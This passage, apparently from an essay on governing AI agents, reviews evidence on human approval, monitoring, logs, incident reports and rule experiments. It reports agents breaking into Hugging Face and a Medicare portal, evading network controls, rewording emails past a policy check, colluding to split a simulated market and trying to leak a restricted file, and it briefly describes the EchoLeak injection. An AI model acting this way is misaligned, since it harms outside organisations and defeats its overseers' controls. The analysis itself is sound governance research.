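Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have found helpful, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, including those in the group that blocked the least.

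Confidence was just as poor a guide in a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the checks provided but failed a requirement. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the other cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

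Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the difference is the time the repair took. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. To catch bad purchases, a company should therefore probably choose an approver who knows about purchasing over one who has used a lot of agents.

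Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. This suggests that automated tests can help people find defects, but also that people stop looking once the tests pass. Dhanorkar found developers doing this at work, where they treated test results as guarantees that code was correct.

### Watching and interrupting

An experienced user may prefer to let an agent run and step in when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, rising to over 40% of sessions among people who had reached 750. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

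Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to actively monitoring the agent. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts because of fatigue, information overload and deadlines, so repeated approval may not mean growing trust. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. Part of that rise is to be expected with auto-approval, though, because a user who approves each step can redirect the agent at the next prompt and has less need to interrupt.

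The comparison also includes unusually heavy users. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have worked differently from the start, or taken on harder tasks that needed more correction.

The data's main limitation is that they don't show whether the interruptions prevented harm. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented a serious failure, but the data don't identify which ones, and they don't count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted. For example, users might interrupt 9 turns in 100, 2 of which would have caused harm.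 At that same 9% interruption rate, they would have stopped 20% of the harmful turns if another 8 went ahead, and all of them if no other turns were harmful.

Monitoring can also come too late. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones, and a monitor would have to notice each one before it happened.

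Monitoring can still help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who oversaw agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors and could approve or veto the agents' steps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of research on this kind of oversight, it helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The studies of approval fatigue support this conclusion, but they don't establish that monitoring prevents more failures than approval does. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run with fewer interruptions.

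### Where to spend the reviewers' time

Reviewers can catch more errors by checking fewer actions more carefully. If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them wrong, reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take almost 17 hours. Reviewers who caught 40% of the errors would stop 8. Spending three minutes on each of the 100 riskiest actions would take 5 hours. If those 100 included 12 of the errors and reviewers caught 80% of them, they would stop 9 or 10. At $40 an hour, the daily cost would fall from about $670 to $200.

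The 40% figure may be too high for someone who approves actions all day. If a reviewer's catch rate followed the pattern in Anthropic's experiment, 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% for the remaining 1,950, she would stop about one error in 20.

Selective review depends on choosing the right actions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, the 100 actions must contain at least 10 of the 20 errors to match the full review. If the company chose the actions at random, they would contain one error on average. The reviewers would usually stop it but would not see the other 19. Even a good selection leaves 8 errors unreviewed, so the company should choose actions by the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of a mistake.

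Reviewers also reject good actions. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, reviewers would refuse about 280 of the 1,980 correct actions a day while stopping 15 errors. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer correct actions, as the 3% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests, but they would presumably stop fewer errors too.

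### When agents produce more than people can review

In March 2026, Amazon reviewed a series of outages on its retail website. The Decoder, citing an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted code change. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before Amazon met to discuss the incidents.

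Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes a statement in which the company blamed its systems for letting a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

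If Amazon's account is right, a senior reviewer would have prevented the outage only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. A limit on how much of the website one engineer's mistake could affect would have helped even if nobody noticed the mistake. Neither account includes failure rates from before and after a new approval rule, so we can't tell from this case whether senior review works. As the case shows, people outside a company can find it hard to establish even whether an approval rule exists.

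Better evidence exists on how review changes when AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as in early 2025. Total changes at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

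The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment.

Even so, the proportion of changes that the company merged and the proportion it later reversed stayed roughly flat. People who think governance prevents little can point to this result, since human review shrank without an obvious rise in failures. But the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, in which case review still mattered. The study can't separate these explanations.

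Reversals are also an incomplete measure of failure. He and colleagues note that counting them misses undiscovered defects, incidents that engineers fix in other ways, and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker measure, because lenient reviewers approve bad code as readily as good code. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level even with a flat reversal rate, because developers made so many more changes.

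Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

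### Whether answerable reviewers take more care

The studies above measured how well people catch errors but didn't vary whether they had to justify the outcome. Older research on automation did. Psychologists found that people who work with automated aids tend to trust them over other evidence, even evidence that contradicts them, and called this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss problems the aid didn't report, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's bad advice. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues warned in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that such aids may change the kinds of errors people make without reducing them.

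In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Accountability for response speed or for a separate tracking task didn't have the same benefit. If this applies to agents, managers will review an agent's orders more carefully when they have to explain the bad ones, but not when their bosses judge them on how quickly they clear the queue. Many companies probably measure speed, because counting approved orders is easier than finding the bad ones.

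The effect was less clear among pilots. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Professionals who know that a mistake could kill people may also have much less room to become more careful than an office worker who approves toner orders.

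Wilkins notes in a thesis that surprisingly little research exists on accountability between people and automated systems. A study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues hints at what such accountability might achieve. After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. But approvers rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong, and telling them takes little effort.

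### The moral crumple zone

A company can put someone in charge of an agent mainly to have a person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

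One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. An approver who allows an agent to run setup.py is in a similar position. If the script deletes a customer's files, the audit log will contain her name, though she could not have known from the prompt what the script would do.

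Blaming an approver who had no real control is unfair, and it can also make failures more likely. If a company can satisfy customers and regulators by dismissing the approver, it bears less of the loss and has less reason to fix the prompt. Conversely, Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken people's sense of moral responsibility, which may erode accountability even when they have real control.

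Supporters of accountability reply that someone who has to answer for an agent should be able to change its limits, refuse its actions and switch it off, and should have enough time and information to use those powers. This is a good answer to the complaint about fairness, but it doesn't ensure that she will catch errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had full authority to refuse the dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it.

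It makes more sense to hold an agent's owner to account for how she set it up than for each action she failed to stop. The head of purchasing can't be expected to spot every bad order among 2,000, but she can decide how much the agent may spend without approval and how many orders each reviewer checks. If she gives one reviewer 17 hours of work a day, the finance director can fairly hold her to account for that decision.

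## Whether logs, identities and incident reports prevent repeated failures

A head of purchasing who can't catch every bad order an AI agent places may still be able to keep the agent from repeating a mistake. She needs a record of what the agent did, and someone has to read it, notice the problem, work out the cause and report it to whoever can fix it. After the fix, someone has to check whether the problem comes back. If people skip any of these steps, the agent will probably keep making the same mistake, even if the log is complete.

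How quickly a company fixes a fault also affects how many failures it prevents. Suppose a fault makes the agent place four bad orders a month, and the company plans to use the agent for another year. Without a fix, there will be 48 bad orders. A fix that prevents three quarters of later bad orders cuts the total to 21 if it takes three months to make, or 15 if it takes one month. If the fix doesn't work, the total is 48 however quickly the company acts.

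Learning from failures can't prevent the first one. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake that would never have happened again, its deployer gains nothing from learning the cause, although a report might protect other companies that use the same agent.

### What a log has to contain

Nian and colleagues illustrate their five requirements for an auditable agent with an example. An agent reads a company's customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs a log that meets all five requirements.

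| Requirement | What the investigator must establish | How the log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It lists a database query but not the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to the action | It omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It has no field for approvals, so nobody can tell whether a person allowed the email |
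| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the tool that sent the email but not the agent or person who started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is genuine | Someone could edit it without leaving a trace |

An incomplete log can lead a company to fix the wrong problem. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and a person then approves a reworded version. If the log contains only the final email and the approval, the approver appears to have been careless. The full history might show that the agent reworded the email until it got past the check, in which case the company should repair the check.

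Logs vary in how well they guard against tampering. The weakest are ordinary files that anyone with access can change. Stronger ones link each entry to the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain, and the strongest add digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected records from undetected tampering.

Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects as evidence that agents are far from auditable. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them classified as critical. Most concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan didn't measure the quality of the projects' logs.

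In tests, the runtime guard, which writes a signed record of each decision, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. That delay is negligible when a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The guard also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a company whose agents make 2,000 harmless calls a day would get 24 false alarms daily, and dealing with them would probably be a far greater burden than the delay.

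The evidence from Nian and colleagues suggests that auditable agents are feasible and that the open-source projects they scanned are far from auditable. But neither the 617 findings nor the 8.3 milliseconds measures whether better logs lead to fewer failures. Nian and colleagues built the tools behind both results, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Identities and delegation records

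A supplier who receives forty wrong orders can't open the purchasing company's logs. It first has to find out whose agent sent them. Bengio and colleagues, in their November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe several proposals that could help:

- A secure digital identity would let the supplier verify which agent placed the order.
- An identifier for each running instance of an agent would distinguish between, for example, two conversations with the same model.
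- A permission system would let the company specify what the agent may do on its behalf, and would keep a log of what the agent did.

With all of these, the supplier would know whom to call, and the company would know which run to examine and who had authorised it. This could save days. But they wouldn't explain why the agent misread the catalogue, and a signed permission covers only what someone allowed the agent to do at the start. Nian and colleagues make this point about one proposal for delegation tokens, which record the authorisation but not the rest of the run.

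Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge these systems. Developers would have to pay for them, connect them to existing software and make them hard to tamper with. A supplier also can't rely on an identity scheme until it is widely adopted, because a careless company could use agents that have no identity under the scheme.

When several agents work together, even a good log may not show which of them caused a failure. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best automated judges identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. A company that relied on such a judge would usually try to fix the wrong step.

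Du and Chen propose a more careful method, in which each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. To test whether a command caused the harm, their software reruns the episode without that command. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, each gets a responsibility score of one half, whereas a conventional automated judge would pick a single culprit. In genuine accidents, the method assigned no blame, while the automated judges always blamed someone. However, Du and Chen wrote the accident benchmark themselves. Exact reruns also require control over the model and its software, so a company that uses a model hosted by someone else would get only statistical evidence.

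Customers can't easily find out in advance whether an agent's developer has prepared for any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, and its fields include autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30.

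Developers also say little about how they handle incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

### What an incident report has to contain

A report that says "the agent ordered too much toner" tells the developer that something went wrong but not what to change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received, such as a misleading catalogue page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled that information, for example overlooking the words "per box".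 (Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable mistakes and don't assume that agents think as people do.)

Depending on the cause, the supplier can correct the catalogue page, the deployer can block it, or the developer can change the model or the software around it. To tell the causes apart, Ezell and colleagues recommend that every report identify the exact version of the model and system, describe the tools the agent used, and include relevant parts of its activity log with private information removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs, including the agent's written reasoning, in case investigators need them. That reasoning can be useful evidence, but it doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

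Public accounts of a vulnerability can leave out its cause. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's private data. They reported the vulnerability, called EchoLeak, to Microsoft, which fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Another developer who wanted to prevent the same failure would therefore have to guess at its cause. The case still went fairly well, because Microsoft fixed the problem before anyone exploited it, as far as the account indicates.

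Logs also have to last until someone notices the failure. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers could arrange to have nothing stored. Thirty days is enough for a deployer that notices a bad order within a week, but not for one that hears about it from a supplier two months later. Keeping all logs for years would solve this problem, but it would also mean storing people's private conversations and documents for that long.

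Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting reports doesn't by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Someone has to analyse them and make changes based on the findings. Reports are currently hard to compare because databases and laws define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rise could mean that people learned nothing from the 2024 incidents, or that many more people were using AI.

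Legal definitions also determine which failures authorities learn about. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which applies to developers of the most advanced models, also includes some events before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Under the EU law, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

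Most failures of a purchasing agent would fall well outside both definitions, as would most near misses, such as a huge order that a manager happened to notice and cancel. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. This seems like a missed opportunity, because a cancelled order can have exactly the same cause as a completed one, and a company can learn from it while losing much less money.

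Automated monitoring won't find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on alerts might have missed many of these or found them later.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how long each step can take. Both happened during OpenAI's internal work, so they aren't strictly deployment failures, but they affected outside organisations.

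In an attack from 11 to 13 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also suggested that the agents were trying to understand how the evaluation was scored more than trying to steal the answers. Outsiders were able to reconstruct this complicated failure about six weeks after it ended, which they could not have done if OpenAI had kept no records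 or refused to share them.

The other intrusion happened earlier and took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

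Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents that the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, up to 54 days after it occurred. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. That was at least 29 days after the team documented the intrusion and 83 days after the intrusion itself, or 84 counting from the American date.

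The government then caused further delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

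The cases differ most in who noticed. Hugging Face discovered the attack on it, which gave OpenAI a specific event to look for. Services Australia appears to have learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, which found it only by searching back through billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI had the evidence for weeks before anyone there looked at it.

The delay may have mattered, because the agent entered the Medicare portal 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had discovered the first intrusion within a week, it would have had two weeks' warning that its agents might break into outside systems. A learning loop is supposed to provide this kind of warning, but OpenAI might still have failed to prevent the second intrusion, since the agents were doing different work and it would have needed to find the right fix in time.

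Investigating a known failure did uncover another that had gone unnoticed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began an extensive review of its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and that this review uncovered the Medicare intrusion.

Both cases led to changes. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Australia's government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents. The responsible minister also asked for the Medicare statistics to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site. The move should make it harder for any intruder to reach these files again, whether or not OpenAI's agents improve.

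OpenAI's changes didn't stop its agents from getting around restrictions. On 20 September, an agent in a training run evaded its network controls and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a much broader pause. OpenAI noticed this failure within five days, compared with up to 54 for the Medicare intrusion, and the agent seems to have done less damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. This suggests that detection improved, though three incidents can't establish a trend. We can't tell whether such failures became less frequent without knowing how many runs OpenAI's agents completed before and after the changes.

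### Pilots and driverless taxis

Aviation has used incident reports for much longer. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates pilots and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

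MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with contributing to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. This is reasonable, because a report about a confusing runway sign gives an airport something specific to fix. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so the long-term fall in accidents can't show how much reporting contributed. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because it also depends on how much pilots trust the system.

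The US also has a compulsory scheme, under which companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the road safety regulator since 2021. These reports depend less on anyone's willingness to admit mistakes, but they can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't caused a crash yet.

Waymo's driverless taxis provide an example. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the taxis illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted about 20 violations and complained to Waymo, and the regulator investigated. Waymo updated its software and in December issued a formal recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. (For software, a recall usually means an update, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage.)

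The district continued to record violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Every step before the fix had worked, and fairly quickly, but the fix was incomplete. Without the district's cameras, which didn't depend on Waymo to report anything, the recall might have looked like a success.

AI agents rarely have an equivalent of the school bus camera, and they have no equivalent of workers' compensation claims. When an agent fails inside a company's own systems, usually only the deployer and the developer can tell whether a fix worked, and both have an interest in finding that it did. Breach-notification laws have a similar limit, since a company must discover a breach before it can notify anyone.

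### Whether punishment discourages reporting

Accountability includes consequences, but fear of them can make people hide information that others need to learn from. Employees have a reason to delete a bad order if they expect to be fired over it, as do companies to keep shorter logs if they expect a lawsuit.

Suppose agents at a group of companies have 100 faults a year. Each fault that someone reports gets fixed, and each unreported fault causes one more failure. If employees report 60% of the faults, the other 40 recur, for a total of 140 failures. The companies then start punishing whoever was responsible. People become more careful, so only 90 faults occur, but they report just 20% of them. The other 72 recur, and the total rises to 162. At that reporting rate, punishment reduces total failures only if it prevents more than 22 of the original 100 faults.

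Logs can weaken this trade-off. If automatic checks of the logs reveal 60% of faults regardless of what people report, punishment no longer lowers the share that is found. The companies then have 90 faults, 36 of which recur, for a total of 126. Agents could be easier to govern than people in this respect, because software can record an agent's every action, so finding faults doesn't depend on anyone admitting them.

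However, companies decide what their software records. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability and compliance can discourage organisations from reporting fully, though they don't measure the effect. Du and Chen add that the parties will dispute ordinary logs once liability is at stake. This suggests that the threat of heavy damages could make deployers more careful but also make investigators' evidence worse.

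Sanctions can increase reporting if they penalize not recording or reporting an incident, rather than the incident itself. The aviation scheme waives the usual penalty for an honest mistake if the person reports it promptly, but not otherwise. As described earlier, large plants reported far more injuries after OSHA fined a few of them for poor records.

The Medicare case shows a difficulty with this approach. Australia's Prime Minister criticised the intrusion and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Another developer could respond by reporting the next intrusion sooner, or by not searching billions of old runs for intrusions that no victim has noticed, since it can't be late in reporting something it never found. A penalty for slow reporting would encourage the second response unless the developer also had a duty to search.

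## Experiments that put AI agents under rules and sanctions

It is hard to tell from a company's own records how much a new rule helped, because other factors may also have affected the results. Researchers can avoid this problem in simulations by giving the same model the same task hundreds of times and changing only the rule.

In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents running on the same language model each held resources and together had to contribute enough to reach a target. The experiment changed only the clause in their instructions that determined who would be eliminated if they fell short. Across seven models, changing this clause shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No clause was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent, for example, was the safest rule with Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous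 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Telling agents which of them will bear a loss can also lead the others to let it happen. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach the target without the poorest, but if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can also hold back and let that happen. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the instructions named it as the agent that would be eliminated, and 22% of the time when they left this out, although the underlying rule was the same. Over three rounds, the agents often worked out the unstated rule, and the elimination rate without the instruction rose to 65%.

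The experiments in this section test governance layers and simulated penalties. None of them holds a person accountable for an agent's failures, so they can't show whether a head of purchasing who is accountable for an agent sets it up more carefully.

### Dividing a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules on agents that could make more money by breaking the rules. Two agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose.

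Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, the other has the opposite costs, and the price of each product is $100 minus the number of units of that product on sale. If the firms compete, each earns about $722 a round and customers pay about $63 per unit. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, each earns $900 and customers pay $70. The agents couldn't message each other, but both saw the market's history and could learn that splitting the market was more profitable.

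The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents had no governance. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might monitor them. In the third, software monitored the market and imposed sanctions, starting with a warning. It then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could eventually suspend the firm. Firms could regain good standing by making both products again.

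In the example, splitting the market earns each firm an extra $178 a round. A 35% fine on $900 is $315, so splitting stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds about 56%. With a 100% fine, that threshold falls to about 20%.

To measure collusion, the researchers compared each run with how competing firms would behave. They measured how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product's sales, then sorted the runs into five tiers from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). In the example, concentration (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) is 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms split the products completely between them. That is 86% higher, which counts as severe because it is above the 80% threshold.

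| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions reduced the average tier in all six combinations of models. The prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

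The threat of sanctions alone was not enough to keep the agents compliant. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. It also sent each firm a notice every round with its status and advice to diversify, so some of the improvement may have come from the feedback and advice. Measuring how much would require a comparison group that received the notices without the fines.

The measure of success also favours the sanctions, because the tiers were based on specialisation and concentration, which the software monitored. Firms can collude without either. If both firms in the example made 15 units of each product, customers would still pay $70 and each firm would earn $750, more than under competition, but the run would fall in tier 0. The software might have detected this collusion, because it also checked for suspiciously similar or synchronised output.

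### Sending out a confidential file

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied a rule that an agent could break in one step, whereas a firm divides a market through many decisions, none of which breaks the rule by itself. The agent worked for an organisation, held a restricted file and had up to six actions to complete a job. A specialist at another organisation could do the job best, but the agent wasn't allowed to send the file there without approval or, in some cases, authorised removal of sensitive content.

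Using the outside specialist was worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent got approval first. The value of doing the job internally varied from 10 points down to 2. With no rule, violations rose from 0% when the internal option was worth 10 points to about 21% when it was worth 2.

Four models each worked through 96 scenarios under six regimes, which made 384 runs per regime.

| What governed the agent | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
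|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permissions | 7 | 93.5% |
| Weaker runtime guard | 22 | 93.2% |
| Better runtime guard | 0 | 95.6% |

The weaker guard failed because it trusted records that the agent could alter.

The detailed rule and the better guard both prevented every violation. With the detailed rule, the agents never tried to send the file out improperly. With the guard, they tried in 51 runs, and it blocked them each time. Their instructions had told them about the guard, but this evidently didn't deter them. A blocked agent could try something else, and in 44 of the 51 runs it went on to finish the task properly.

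A company can rely on a written rule only if its next model follows the rule as well as the current one does, and on a guard only if the guard covers every way the file could leave.

The completion figures count a task as a failure if the agent broke the rule to finish it, which makes governance appear to have no downside. If every violation also finished the task, agents with no rule finished 378 tasks in total, compared with 367 under the better guard. The guard therefore prevented 46 violations and, on that assumption, left about 11 more tasks unfinished, which is a good trade if the files are sensitive.

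Abdullah X's score for the value of the work, which deducts small amounts for things like blocked actions, averaged 7.5 points with no rule, 6.8 under the better guard and 6.2 with the detailed rule. The detailed rule probably lowered the score somewhat more than the guard did because it told agents to use the internal option whenever they could. Approvals took a point off the score but didn't delay work for days, so the experiment doesn't address the delays that critics of governance worry about.

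### Why the written rule worked in only one study

Incentives are the obvious explanation. An agent with the confidential file gave up only 1 point in 10 by asking for approval, while a firm in the market example would give up about a fifth of its profit if it stopped splitting. The market agents also had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and the notice prohibiting collusion included another instruction to maximise profit.

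But some agents follow written rules even when doing so is expensive. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the instructions required a certified supplier for large purchases but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

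The clarity of the rule probably matters too. An agent can easily check whether a supplier has a certificate or whether a file is leaving the organisation. Detecting when a firm has started dividing the market is harder, because a firm specialises somewhat even when it competes honestly. In the earlier example, a competing firm makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. Abdullah X's detailed rule also specified what the agent should do instead of breaking it. Agents broke the brief rule, which gave no such alternative, 27 times.

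The tasks also differed in length. The agent with the file had at most six actions, while the firms traded for dozens of rounds and kept notes on which strategies had worked. An agent that follows a prohibition in the first round may gradually stop following it after twenty rounds in which specialising raised its profit.

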